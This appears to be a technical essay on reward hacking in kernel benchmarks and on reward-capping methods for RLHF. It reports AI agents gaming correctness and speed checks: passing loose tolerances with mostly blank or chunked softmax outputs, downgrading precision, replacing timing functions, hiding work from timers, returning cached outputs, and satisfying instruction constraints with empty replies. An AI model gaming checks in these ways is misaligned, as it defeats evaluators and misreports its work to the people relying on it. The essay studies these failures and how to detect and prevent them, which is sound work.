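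| Problem | Largest correct output | Zeros pass at 0.01 | Zeros pass at 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.000004 | Yes | Yes |
| Frobenius normalisation | 0.00004 | Yes | Yes |
| Minimum along one dimension | 0.0036 | Yes | No |
| L2 normalisation | 0.0068 | Yes | No |

Softmax raises e to the power of each number in a row, then divides each result by the sum of the results, so the outputs are positive and add up to 1. The KernelBench problem has 4,096 rows of 393,216 entries, so the average correct output is 1/393,216, or about 0.0000025. The 16-bit tolerance is roughly 4,000 times that average, and even the float32 tolerance is about 25 times the largest correct output.

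The rows were probably lengthened to make timings more reliable. *Kevin*, a 2025 paper on training a model to write kernels, notes that many of KernelBench's original inputs were so small that launching a kernel took up much of its measured run time. A later version of the benchmark enlarged them. But lengthening a softmax row also shrinks every output in it, so the change may have inadvertently weakened the correctness test.

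### Two wrong kernels that scored well

Agarwal and colleagues found two kernels among their own results that had passed the softmax check with wrong answers. One split each row of 393,216 entries into 384 chunks of 1,024 and applied softmax to each chunk separately, so each row added up to 384 instead of 1. Its outputs were on average 384 times too large, but they were still only about 0.001, well within 0.01 of the correct values. This kernel scored 1.741 times the baseline speed.

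The other kernel wrote only 0.3% of its output, and its rows added up to 0.0026. These figures suggest that it computed a small part of each row more or less correctly and left the rest at zero. Its score of 283 times the baseline speed is consistent with this, since 0.3% of the work should take about 0.3% of the time.

Agarwal and colleagues investigated the mostly blank kernel only because of its 283-fold speedup. That gain is physically impossible because softmax on an array this large is limited by how fast the GPU can read and write memory. The chunked kernel looked plausible, and they treated it as their best result for two days. They don't say what made them look again, but the row sums show that its output was wrong. KernelBench's separate screen for cheating missed both kernels because it checks for calls to existing libraries, and neither kernel made any.

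Neither result came from training on this reward, since Agarwal and colleagues trained no models and got both kernels by ordinary random sampling. The chunked kernel looks like a common programming mistake, in which the code handles a long row in pieces and never combines them. Both results are in effect empty passes, but they are little evidence about whether a model learned to exploit the tolerance. They show that exploitable answers already turn up in a model's samples, which is all reinforcement learning would need to start making them more likely.

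### One tolerance for every problem

A tighter tolerance of 0.0001 would have caught the chunked kernel, whose errors are about 0.001, but not the mostly blank one. It also rejects good kernels. Zhang and colleagues compared tolerances of 0.001 and 0.0001 on KernelBench's 100 single-operation problems in float32. With the tighter one, the share of problems solved fell from 99% to 83% for GPT-5.5 and from 95% to 71% for Claude Opus 4.7. They attribute the drop to long sums, where ordinary rounding error comes close to 0.0001.

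The tighter tolerance also raised GPT-5.5's average speed on these problems from 0.90 to 1.25 times PyTorch's, although no kernel had changed. The average rose because the problems that dropped out were mostly ones where its kernels were slow.

Sarkar argues that tolerances are typically 10 to 1,000 times too loose. Sarkar and Zhang and colleagues can both be right, though they seem to disagree, because no single tolerance suits both a softmax with outputs of 0.0000025 and a sum of a million numbers. Sarkar set a separate tolerance for each operation and number format, and compared outputs with a 64-bit calculation on inputs of varied sizes. In a test set, this caught all nine faulty kernels, which had each passed an ordinary check, and passed all 15 correct ones. Sarkar wrote the faults in deliberately, so the result doesn't show how often models make them. Sarkar also doesn't report the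 ordinary check's tolerance, which matters because one of the faults doubles every output, and an error that large passes only if the tolerance is very loose or the outputs are tiny.

### Searching for speed within the tolerance

Precision downgrades are the clearest evidence of systems using up a tolerance under pressure to be fast. Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, an NVIDIA benchmark of 235 kernel problems, ran AI agents that repeatedly wrote, timed and improved kernels. Each round of agents could build on the valid kernels from the round before. The checks flagged 589 submissions, or 14.5% of the total:

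| Exploit | Submissions | Share of all submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Lower precision than the problem required | 259 | 6.4% |
| Replacing the functions that measure time | 134 | 3.3% |
| Hiding work where the timer did not look | 100 | 2.5% |
| Returning stored outputs | 67 | 1.6% |
| Others | 29 | 0.7% |

A typical downgrade did the arithmetic in float16 and converted the answer back to float32 at the end. This resembles edge settling more than an empty pass. The kernel does the intended calculation, but accuracy beyond the tolerance earns no reward, and lower-precision arithmetic is faster. The search did not change any model's parameters, so selection for speed was enough to produce the behaviour.

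In *CUDA-L1*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model using GRPO with speed as the reward. Some of the model's kernels stored an output with its input's memory address, then returned that output whenever a new input arrived at the same address. The stored output had been computed from different data, so it should have failed the correctness check, but Li and colleagues report that in a few cases every value fell within tolerance and the output passed.

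They don't name the problems, but the long softmax shows how this could happen. For inputs between 0 and 1, every correct output lies between about 0.0000015 and 0.000004, so the answers to any two random inputs differ by at most 0.000003. Li and colleagues tested each kernel on 1,000 random inputs, up from five in earlier work. That makes a lucky pass much less likely on most problems but doesn't help when all random inputs have nearly the same answer.

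Li and colleagues also added a second model that inspected the code whenever the reward jumped. Such a check would probably inspect a 283-fold speedup but ignore a 1.741-fold one. Timing exploits were a larger problem than the tolerance. Early in training, 82 of 250 kernels appeared faster because they ran work where the timer didn't measure it.

*Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (Tehrani, Emara and colleagues, 2026) also used an absolute tolerance in its reward, for a much stronger model. A kernel received no reward unless every output was within 0.001 of the reference. If it passed, its reward rose with its speed. The formula gives 0.55 for a kernel that matches the speed of the compiler used for comparison, and practically 1 for one 283 times faster. On the long softmax, a kernel that returned zeros would pass the tolerance test.

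Tehrani and colleagues list six kinds of reward hacking, none of which relies on the tolerance. Most involve a kernel that never runs or does nothing useful. This is mildly reassuring, but their defences look for such tricks in the source code, so a kernel that runs and gets small numbers wrong would be harder to detect.

### When lower precision is legitimate

Lower precision is often a sensible way to save computation, since many neural networks work well with coarse arithmetic. Lin and colleagues accept it if the input and output formats match the problem's and the result meets a tight tolerance, because some problems don't need all 32 bits. But it is difficult to set a tolerance that separates the errors caused by coarse arithmetic from the harmless differences caused by adding numbers in another order.

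Rounding a number between 1 and 2 to float16 changes it by up to 0.0005. KernelBench's float32 test allows an error of 0.0002 to 0.0003 for numbers in that range, so it would catch many downgrades to float16. With the tolerance of 0.001 that Zhang and colleagues need for long sums, the test would allow an error of 0.002 to 0.003, and a single rounding to float16 would always pass.

Letting the reference program use the same reduced precision avoids part of this problem. NVIDIA's TF32 mode speeds up float32 matrix multiplication by rounding its inputs to about as many digits as float16 keeps, while preserving float32's much larger range. KernelBench timed PyTorch without this mode, which users can turn on with one setting, so a kernel could seem fast merely by using it. Zhang and colleagues removed this unfair advantage by turning TF32 on for PyTorch as well, and the average speed of GPT-5.5's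 kernels on multi-step problems fell from 1.67 to 0.88 times PyTorch's.

A computational shortcut violates the specification when the kernel is accurate only on the test inputs. Float16 cannot hold numbers above 65,504, so a float16 kernel that works on inputs between 0 and 1 may fail on larger ones. Formulas that need less computation can cause the same problem. One of GPT-5.5's kernels computed a variance as the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean, which needs fewer passes through memory but loses accuracy when the two values are close. Its error was below 0.0001 on the usual inputs and 0.236 when Zhang and colleagues tripled them.

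The same float16 kernel can be a good optimisation in one setting and a violation in another. If a user needs three reliable digits over a known range, float16 may be enough. But if the problem requires float32 accuracy on any reasonable input, passing a loose test doesn't make float16 acceptable. A benchmark should therefore state the required accuracy and range, because otherwise the tolerance defines them.

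### Checks that catch the wrong softmax

Agarwal and colleagues propose three kinds of check in place of the ordinary tolerance: error relative to the output's magnitude, the share of the output that the kernel wrote, and known properties of the operation. They say any of these would detect both wrong kernels. The table compares these checks and some others on four wrong outputs, including one in which every entry is 1/393,216. It assumes that the chunked kernel filled its whole output, as its row sums suggest.

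| Check | All zeros | Mostly blank | Chunked | Same value everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerance of 0.01 | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Tolerance of 0.0001 | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Reject outputs that are all zero | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Error relative to output size | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Share of output written | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes |
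| Rows add up to 1 | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| One large input in each row, tolerance of 0.01 | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |

**Error relative to the output's size.** Agarwal and colleagues divide the square root of the sum of squared errors by the square root of the sum of squared reference values, and the result must be below 2%. They also require the largest error to be below 5% of the largest reference value. Neither measure depends on the scale of the answers. An output of zeros has an error of 100% on both measures, and the constant output has an error of about 27% on the first.

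Dividing each entry's error by that entry's value would be less reliable than dividing by the size of the whole output. Agarwal and colleagues once did something similar with a minimum divisor of 10⁻¹², and three correct kernels appeared wrong by a factor of 10¹¹. Dividing by the size of the whole output avoids this unless the whole output is zero. Zhang and colleagues found three KernelBench problems whose correct output is zero for every input, and GPT-5.5 earned speedups of 34 to 235 times on them by returning zeros. Because those answers were correct, the fix was to remove the problems.

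Relative error also misses mistakes that cancel out. In one problem, a kernel had to compute the average hinge loss over a 32,768 × 32,768 table of random predictions. Kimi K2.6 wrote a kernel that matched the correct labels to rows instead of columns, but the average came out almost the same because the predictions were random. The expected difference is about 0.00001, while the average is about 1. Predictions that depended on the column's label would expose the mistake.

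**Share of output written.** Counting the nonzero entries catches a kernel that leaves most of its output blank. The right share depends on the operation, so Agarwal and colleagues compare the kernel's share with the reference's. One of their legitimate kernels had nonzero values in only 50.01% of its output because the rest of the correct answer was zero. The count doesn't check whether the values are right, so it would probably miss the chunked kernel, despite their claim.

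A checker can also pass incorrect code if old data remains in memory. *Kevin* (2025) describes a fault in KernelBench's checker, which ran the reference first and then let the tested kernel reuse the memory that held the correct answer. A kernel that computed only part of its output got the correct values for the rest from that memory, so it would have passed even with a tolerance of zero. Running the tested kernel first fixed this.

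A checker can test for properties that the correct output must have. For example, softmax rows must add up to 1, and L2 normalisation must produce vectors of length 1. These tests take little compute and need no reference output, but many operations have no such property. A kernel can also pass while getting individual entries wrong, as when a softmax kernel ignores its input and fills each row of n entries with 1/n.

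Zhang and colleagues test each kernel on the original inputs and on versions multiplied by 3, 0.01 and −1. Negating the inputs exposed a kernel that returned its input unchanged instead of setting negative numbers to zero. It had passed on the original inputs, which were all positive, and scored 374 times PyTorch's speed. But simple rescaling hardly affects the long softmax. Tripling the inputs raises its largest output only to about 0.000008, so a kernel that returns only zeros would still pass all four tests.

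Changing one input in each row works much better. If a random entry in each row is 13.4 and the rest lie between 0 and 1, the correct output for that entry is about 0.5. A kernel that returns all zeros is then off by 0.5, and the chunked kernel returns almost 1. But this test barely checks the other entries. Their correct outputs are now so small that a kernel could set them all to zero and pass even the relative-error check, so the checker needs the ordinary inputs as well.

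*A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) argues for tests with no tolerance. They include running the same input twice to see whether the output changes, varying the array's dimensions, and checking that invalid values carry through from input to output. An invalid number in a softmax row should make the entire row invalid, so a kernel that always returned zeros would fail. The paper concludes that what a check examines matters more than its threshold. Part of its evidence is that its verifier and the ordinary check disagreed 1,487 times in one direction and 14 in the other. This is weak evidence, because a tighter threshold would also produce disagreements mostly in one direction. Such tests may also reject kernels that many users would accept. When Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 review fast kernels for cheating, most of the 34 that it alone flagged involved invalid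 numbers or similar edge cases.

### A near-repeat of the flaw

Agarwal and colleagues almost built the same weakness into their own benchmark when they wrote 12 problems based on recommender systems. In the first draft, one problem's largest correct output was 0.0125, only 1.25 times the 16-bit tolerance, so zeros would have failed only on entries above about 0.0101. After they rescaled the starting values, the largest output in every problem was at least 38.9 times the tolerance.

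That margin still describes only the largest entry. In the softmax test with one large input per row, the largest output is 50 times the tolerance, but the row would still pass if its other 393,215 entries were all zero. A benchmark designer can get a better measure by counting the entries in the correct output that would fail the check if replaced with zero.

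## Capping a reward to limit over-optimisation

Many scores become misleading at high values, unlike a kernel's numerical error, where a smaller error does mean a result closer to the right answer. Chatbot training, for example, usually relies on a reward model, a network that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answer they would prefer. Some of the answers it scores highest are very bad. Capping the reward before the score becomes misleading removes the incentive to push the score further. A flat region in the reward can therefore help, even though answers with different scores then receive the same reward.

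### Scores that help and then harm

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes over-optimisation, in which training against a fixed reward model nearly always raises that model's score, but people's opinion of the answers improves only for a while and then often gets worse. Measuring this takes many human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced the people with a large "gold" reward model and trained smaller models to imitate its preferences. Larger imitating models and more data reduced over-optimisation but didn't eliminate it.

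Suppose a reward model gives an answer one point for each supporting detail. The first few details help the reader, but later ones get in the way, so the true quality of an answer with n details is n − n²/10.

| Details | Score | Score capped at 5 | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 7 | 5 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 10 | 5 | 0 |

Without a cap, training pushes the model to ten details and beyond, where the answer is no better than one with none. A cap at 5 gives every answer with at least five details the same reward. If the original model used few details, a small penalty for moving away from it then selects exactly five. This is edge settling, but here the designer wants the policy at the edge. The cap doesn't penalise extra details, so a small bonus for long answers could send the policy back to ten.

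*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* gives a geometric reason why the true reward rises and then falls. Early in training, a policy can often improve both the proxy reward (the score it trains on) and the true reward. Eventually it reaches a limit on what any policy can do, and from there it can raise the proxy reward only by giving up something else, which may lower the true reward. If there is a known limit on how far the two rewards differ, the post proposes stopping training at the last point before the true reward could start to fall. The post acknowledges that this can sacrifice a lot of reward.

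A commenter on the post objects that the main problem is proxies that fail completely in some situations. If a proxy is within ε of the true value everywhere, the outcome that maximises it is at most 2ε worse than the best one, so over-optimisation can't do much damage. A cap therefore helps most when the proxy fails at high scores. It doesn't prevent a bad answer that scores just below the cap.

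More recent scoring methods have the same problem. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained models with rubrics (lists of criteria for judging an answer). On medical questions unlike those in training, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy kept rising to 72%. In a similar test on science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

### Holding each score near its useful limit

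In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) tried to stop optimising at the point where quality peaked. They trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely the reply's wording matched a reference reply, and another measured whether it had the same intent, such as asking a question. They judged quality by an average of other measures of lexical quality and diversity instead of human ratings.

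In one study, researchers first trained policies on each of two scores separately. Each time, evaluation results rose and then fell, and the researchers called the score's value at the turning point its proxy point. Because the scores were correlated, the best pair of values when using both differed from the two proxy points. A designer who uses several scores therefore can't safely find each score's limit separately.

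Their most successful method keeps the policy as close as possible to the original model while holding each average score at its proxy point. Training raises a score's weight when its average is too low and lowers it when the average is too high. The weight can become negative, so unlike a flat cap, this method pushes the policy back if it overshoots.

Across five random seeds, this method did slightly better than one that only required each score to reach its proxy point, and both beat ordinary PPO. The variant most like a cap, which maximised the scores but kept each below its proxy point, did less well. Moskovitz and colleagues attribute this to unstable training, so it isn't clear evidence against caps. Setting the thresholds 10% lower or 10% higher gave worse results. In the example with supporting details, a cap 10% too high would lose only 1% of the quality, so an error in setting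 the cap may do more harm with real scores.

These constraints apply to average scores, so a policy can meet them by mixing answers that score too low with answers that score too high. In the same example, a policy that gives no details half the time and ten details the other half has an average score of 5, which is on target, but an average true quality of 0. Capping each answer at 5 avoids this problem, because the same policy then averages 2.5, half as much as one that always gives five details. The requirement to stay close to the original model should discourage such extremes, but it doesn't rule them out.

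The method also needs a way to measure true quality. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) adapted it to a single learned reward model, but still located the proxy point by comparing that model's scores with a gold model's. Moskovitz and colleagues saved computing time by searching for the thresholds during a single training run, but they still had to measure true quality periodically.

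### Fixed ceilings, moving ceilings and saturation

In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested caps on a learned reward model by training Gemma2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model, with PPO on general chat prompts. Lowering a fixed ceiling on the reward reduced the final reward-model score but raised the win rate, the share of comparisons in which another language model preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's. A stronger KL penalty had a similar effect.

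They recommend a reward that levels off gradually, which they call Preference as Reward (PAR):

reward = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)),

where d is the answer's score minus the score of a reference answer from the original model. Raising d from 0 to 1 adds 0.23 to the reward, while raising it from 4 to 5 adds only 0.01. The reward is also the reward model's own estimate of the probability that a person would prefer the new answer to the reference.

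The table gives results after one pass through the training data, on two standard chat benchmarks. The win rate is adjusted for answer length.

| Reward | Win rate against the original model | MT-Bench score (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| No training with rewards | 50% | 4.56 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Clipped to one standard deviation around the running mean | 0% | 1.26 |
| Rescaled by the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 4.88 |
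| PAR | 70.8% | 5.06 |

The raw score led to severe over-optimisation. When a user asked for slides about computer chips in aerospace, one model strung technical and space-related words together into nonsense.

Clipping also failed, which is surprising because it looks like a cap. It probably failed because the policy could raise that cap by scoring higher. As the policy's scores rose, so did the running mean, and the highest available reward rose with it. Rescaling instead kept the reward between 0 and 1, so each extra point of score added less reward as the range of scores grew.

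Where the curve is steepest also seems to matter. Fu and colleagues found that the reward model's preference estimates tracked the win rate up to about 0.8 (d = 1.4) and became less reliable beyond that. They also tried a curve similar to PAR's but steepest at d = 3, where the estimate is 0.95. Training with it was slow at first and led to reward hacking later. This curve also bounded the reward, but it gave the strongest incentive where the score was already unreliable. PAR's slope at d = 1.4 is still 64% of its maximum, so a hard cap there might protect better against reward hacking, although they didn't test one.

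A designer who checks the model during training and keeps the best version will benefit less from PAR than these benchmark figures suggest. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR does little to improve the best version. Its main advantage is keeping performance high for longer, so the choice of when to stop training matters less.

The benefit also depended on the model and the training method. With PPO, training on the raw score eventually ruined Gemma2-9B and Llama 3.1-8B, while PAR kept them stable. Qwen3-4B improved steadily with either. With GRPO, PAR helped less. Llama's win rate fell from about 0.68 to 0.52 with the raw score and ended near 0.62 with PAR. Qwen finished slightly higher with the raw score (0.84 against 0.81).

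Fu and colleagues think that PAR helps mainly by stabilising PPO's value function, which GRPO doesn't have. Group-relative advantages could also explain the difference between PPO and GRPO. Suppose four answers have d values of 4.0, 4.2, 4.4 and 5.0. PAR compresses their rewards into a range of about 0.01, but dividing by the standard deviation spreads them out again. The best answer gets an advantage of 1.50 with PAR and 1.60 with the raw score, so PAR hardly slows training. A hard cap at d = 3 would give all four answers the same reward and an advantage of zero. A designer who wants to limit over-optimisation when using GRPO should therefore prefer a reward that is completely flat above the cap.

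### Flat bands and thresholds on newer models

Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, used a band to correct a different problem. Some benchmarks add a constraint to a request and use a program to check only the constraint. When one request also required exactly five numbers, DeepSeek V4 Pro replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4,". The reply passed the check, but language models that judged its quality gave it 2 out of 10, compared with 9.33 for DeepSeek's answer without the constraint.

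Training on such checks rewards these empty passes, so Yoon and colleagues added a second score, the average log-probability per token that the original model assigns to an answer, given only the request. An answer that ignores the request tends to score low. But rewarding this score without limit produced repetitive text, which scores well because it is highly predictable.

The proposed solution is a band with different limits for each prompt. The lower limit is the score of the original model's answer to the full prompt, and the upper limit is the score of its answer to the request alone. An answer inside the band gets a fixed bonus of 0.1 if it meets at least one constraint. An answer below the band gets only the reward from the checks, and one above it gets nothing. The reported results are averages over five model settings, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

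| Training | Constraint score (out of 100) | Answer quality (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 27.0 | 4.51 |
| Checks only | 44.9 | 2.96 |
| Checks and band | 34.6 | 4.59 |

The band preserved quality but reduced the gain in the constraint score by 57%. Much of that gain may have been worthless, since answers like the five numbers contributed to it. On three broader tests of instruction following, models trained with the band beat the original models on 40 of 45 measures, compared with 14 of 45 for models trained on checks alone. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the flat bonus from the effect of the two limits, but it shows that a band on an unreliable score can be useful.

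A plain cap did worse in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026). The paper used a reward model to steer Qwen3-8B as it generated text, without changing its parameters. The table gives the average reward-model score for two steering methods. Without steering, the average was 2.95.

| Steering method | Raw score | Capped score | Threshold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
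| Reward-guided search | 3.26 | 3.29 | 3.40 |
| Controlled decoding | 3.10 | 2.96 | 3.37 |

With controlled decoding, the cap removed almost all of the improvement. Wang and colleagues say that it erased the distinction between acceptable answers and better ones. But they measured the results with the same uncapped reward model that guided the decoding, which puts a method designed not to maximise that score at a disadvantage. The capped version also had the highest diversity and coherence of the controlled-decoding methods. They had GPT-4 compare their threshold method with several alternatives, but not with the cap, so the cap's effect on real quality is unknown.

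The threshold reward gives almost nothing to answers below a threshold score and almost the maximum to answers above it. Wang and colleagues prove that a hard threshold is optimal when rewards must lie between 0 and B and training includes a KL penalty. The penalty limits how far the policy moves from the original model, so the designer should use the full range of rewards to separate good answers from bad ones. In their example, the original model gives a biased answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time, and the user values the biased answer at 1 and the neutral one at 2. Using those values as rewards raises the neutral answer's share to only 23%, while using 0 and 3 raises it to 69%.

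The best threshold equals the average value that the resulting policy delivers, so it differs between prompts. But the proof assumes that the learned score is what the user really wants. If the score is inaccurate at its highest values, a threshold at least avoids favouring those values over merely good ones.

### Maximising under a cap

A cap limits how much reward is available, but an agent that maximises expected reward still gains by raising the probability of getting the full amount. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a very capable AI system whose goal is to make exactly one million paperclips. Because it can never be completely sure of its count, it could keep counting and inspecting the paperclips, and building more computers to check for mistakes.

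Allowing a range, such as 999,000 to 1,001,000 paperclips, turns the goal into a hard tolerance band. The goal becomes easier to reach, but the expected reward is now the probability that the number of paperclips is in the range, and that probability can always get a little closer to 1.

A secondary penalty on what the agent uses can stop it from checking its work endlessly. Suppose the agent starts with a 10% chance of having failed, and each check carries a penalty of 0.001 and cuts that chance to a tenth. The first check adds 0.09 to the expected reward and the second adds 0.009, but the third would add only 0.0009, so the agent stops after two. Without the penalty, it would never stop. The designer would need to penalise the use of everything the agent might use, and Bostrom's example is worrying because an inventive agent could find resources that the designer didn't think to include.

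The argument applies most directly to an agent that plans by calculating expected reward. A policy that learns from sampled outcomes gets almost no training signal once failures are rare. Training alone therefore seems unlikely to produce endless checking, unless the model learns to plan by calculating expected reward for some other reason.

Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, found that learned policies can fail under a bounded reward for a different reason. An agent in a small grid world had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. It also received a reward, capped at a total of 0.75 per episode, for relieving three simulated needs, such as the need to explore. Metoyer then added an action that earned this reward by resetting the needs directly, without any useful work.

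PPO solved the task in 71 of 80 runs without the reset action but in only 2 of 80 with it, even though the reward still favoured solving the task. On each of 200 sampled layouts, some solution earned more than 0.75, and the best plans found used the reset once or twice before going on to the goal. The agents' behaviour stayed close to random, so the easy reward seems to have kept them from learning the longer task. A penalty of 0.1 per reset restored success in every run, but a penalty of 0.01 did so in only 3 of 20. These are small simulated tasks with one learning algorithm, but they show that an exploit can still do harm when the reward it can earn is limited.

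### Satisficers and quantilizers

Another response is to build an agent that doesn't maximise. One such agent is a satisficer, the economist Herbert Simon's term for an agent that accepts any option that is good enough. Unlike a maximiser with a capped reward, it can settle for a plan with a 95% chance of success even if one with a 99% chance is available.

Stuart Armstrong argued in a 2011 LessWrong post, *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, that satisficing isn't safe either. A satisficer can choose an extreme plan if it meets its standard, and building a maximiser, or becoming one, is a simple way to meet almost any standard. A satisficer wouldn't necessarily do this, since many other plans are also good enough. Its definition leaves open which plan it will choose, so the danger depends on how it searches.

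Jessica Taylor's 2016 paper on quantilizers specifies how to make that choice. The designer starts with a base distribution γ over actions, such as those people would ordinarily take. A q-quantilizer ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction q of the probability in γ, and picks at random from that part in proportion to γ. With q = 0.1, it picks from the best tenth of ordinary behaviour, and with a very small q it acts almost like a maximiser.

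The safety guarantee follows from the definition. Restricting γ to a fraction q of its probability multiplies the probability of any remaining action by 1/q, and every other action gets zero. So for any cost c(a) that is never negative,

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under γ.

If one ordinary action in a million is catastrophic, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of choosing a catastrophic one. This limit holds even if the designer doesn't know which actions are dangerous or how the utility function is flawed. Choosing the best of ten samples from γ has the same limit, because taking ten samples makes any action at most ten times as likely to appear.

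The guarantee depends on the quality of the base distribution, and it weakens over many decisions. If harm requires a particular sequence of five actions, and the agent quantilizes each one separately with q = 0.1, the sequence can become 100,000 times as likely as under γ. Quantilizing over whole plans limits the factor to ten, but good plans may be very rare in the base distribution.

Language models trained on a threshold reward can approximate quantilizers. When the KL penalty is very weak, the ideal policy is the restricted model from Dymetman's analysis, which is a quantilizer with q equal to the original model's pass rate.

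A bounded reward gives a weaker guarantee of the same kind. If rewards lie between 0 and B and the KL penalty has weight β, the ideal policy makes no answer more than e^(B/β) times as likely as it was before training. With B = 1 and β = 0.5, the factor is about 7. But Fu and colleagues used β = 0.005, which would allow a factor of e^200, so this guarantee can't explain PAR's success. The guarantee protects against over-optimisation only if the designer keeps the penalty strong as well as capping the reward.

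### When a cap is better than a slope

A slope is better than a cap if higher scores still mean better outcomes. They usually do when the score measures a physical error, such as a room's distance from its target temperature, at least until the error is too small for the sensor to detect. They do less often when the score comes from a learned reward model or a simple measure that stands in for something complicated. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that how well training works depends on the proxy's accuracy among the best answers. A cap discards the most important information if the proxy can still rank those answers, but mostly noise if it can't.

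The designer can find where to cap the reward by taking answers from several points in training and comparing their scores with human judgements. If quality levels off or falls above some score, the reward should stop rising at that score. The designer needs to repeat the comparison for new kinds of prompt, because the damage in *Rubric Dropout* was largest on questions unlike those in training.

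Above the cap, the main reward is flat, so only secondary terms influence the policy. A penalty for moving away from the original model is fairly safe if that model was reasonable, because it brings the policy back to the edge of the flat region. A preference for short answers, high speed or low effort is riskier, since it can keep changing the behaviour when the main reward no longer counteracts it. If the designer can't remove such a term, a small slope towards a known good outcome may be safer than a flat top.

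A cap also won't fix a score that gives full marks to a bad answer. DeepSeek's five numbers fully met the constraint, and a kernel that returns zeros can pass a tolerance test without an extreme score. In these cases the designer has to change what the score measures.

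## Testing a banded reward for exploitation and repairing it

A policy that sits at the edge of a tolerance band, or passes without doing the work, usually earns a high score, so a designer has to test for both faults. The easiest tests need no training, others need only a record of the trained policy's outcomes, and the most demanding need new training runs.

### Scoring trivial outputs before training

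The designer should first score outputs that take no work, such as zeros, a constant, an empty answer, the unchanged input and the average answer from the training data. If any of these scores well, a policy can earn reward without doing the task. *Anchor* (2026), a set of 300 business software tasks for AI agents, includes such a test, and doing nothing earned zero on every task. According to *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026), an earlier audit found that τ-bench, which tests agents that use software tools, counted empty responses as successes.

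A reward test should also check that good answers pass. *Anchor*'s reference solutions earned full reward on all 300 tasks. Agarwal and colleagues ran a known-correct, hand-written kernel through their whole testing process, which exposed four of the ten measurement errors they found. Two of the ten had hidden real speedups, and a test with zeros would never reveal such errors.

Answers just inside and just outside the band can show whether its edge is where the designer intended. *Gaia2* (2026), another benchmark for AI agents, tests its checker on reference answers altered in ways known to keep them valid or make them invalid. For a numerical band, the designer can shift a correct answer by 0.9 and 1.1 times the intended tolerance. Only the first should pass. If both pass, the real tolerance is looser than intended, perhaps because the checker adds an absolute tolerance to a relative one.

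These tests only cover tricks the designer can think of. In *Gaia2*, an agent trained on the checker's score learned to put increasingly complex code into its outputs, which led the language model judging them to accept wrong answers. An extra check on output style fixed this.

### Recording a finer measure

During training, the designer should record a measure that is finer than the reward and does not affect it, such as the signed error in physical units. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained a model to give a decision and the features that justify it, using deliberately weakened checkers, and recorded an exact score alongside. Three of the four kinds of weakness caused problems that showed up in the exact score but not in the checkers' own scores.

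One checker tested only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision. Late in training, one explanation cited eight features when three were enough to determine it. Another checker tested only whether the decision was correct, and the model soon got it right every time. This checker gave no learning signal in 137 of 150 training steps, and the exact score fell from 0.731 to 0.714. Training on the exact score raised it to 0.871.

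The designer should also avoid using the finer measure to choose which training run to keep. Choosing the best of many runs is a weak form of optimisation, and it favours runs that happen to exploit flaws in the finer measure.

### Plotting where outcomes fall

Dividing each signed error by the band's half-width puts the band's edges at −1 and +1. A histogram on this scale shows more than an average, because outcomes clustered at both edges can average to zero. A cluster near one edge suggests that a secondary penalty is pushing outcomes toward it. Clusters near both edges, each made up of attempts that started on that side, suggest that the policy stopped learning soon after it entered the band.

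Economists have a formal test for a related pattern, in which people who know a cutoff and can control which side of it they land on cluster just on the favourable side. The test, from *Manipulation of the running variable in the regression discontinuity design* (McCrary, 2008), looks for a jump in the density of cases at the cutoff. McCrary found no jump in elections to the US House of Representatives, where none was likely, but found one in the House's roll-call votes.

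A density test would miss ordinary edge settling. In the running example with noise of s = 0.1, outcomes scatter smoothly around 0.73, so their density has no jump at the band edge of 1. A jump suggests that outcomes were selected after being checked, for example by an agent that runs the checker on its own drafts and submits only those that pass.

The test needs a record of the failures as well as the passes. It can also raise a false alarm when answers are round numbers. If many disruptions last 10 minutes and a model often predicts 15, many of its errors will fall exactly at the edge of a five-minute band.

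### Rescoring at tighter tolerances

The designer can rescore the recorded outcomes with a narrower band without new training. Suppose one policy aims at the target and its outcomes have a standard deviation of 0.5, while another aims at 0.73 with a standard deviation of 0.1.

| Test | Aims at 0, spread 0.5 | Aims at 0.73, spread 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Full width | 95% pass | 99.7% pass |
| Three quarters of the width | 87% | 58% |
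| Half the width | 68% | 1% |
| Full width, every outcome shifted up by 0.3 | 91% | 38% |
| Full width, every outcome shifted down by 0.3 | 91% | 100% |

The second policy looks better under the training reward and far worse at half the width. Outcomes spread evenly across the band would pass the half-width test 50% of the time, so a rate far below that means they gather away from the centre. (For clicks spread evenly over a rectangular button, the comparable figure is 25%, because halving both dimensions leaves a quarter of the area.)

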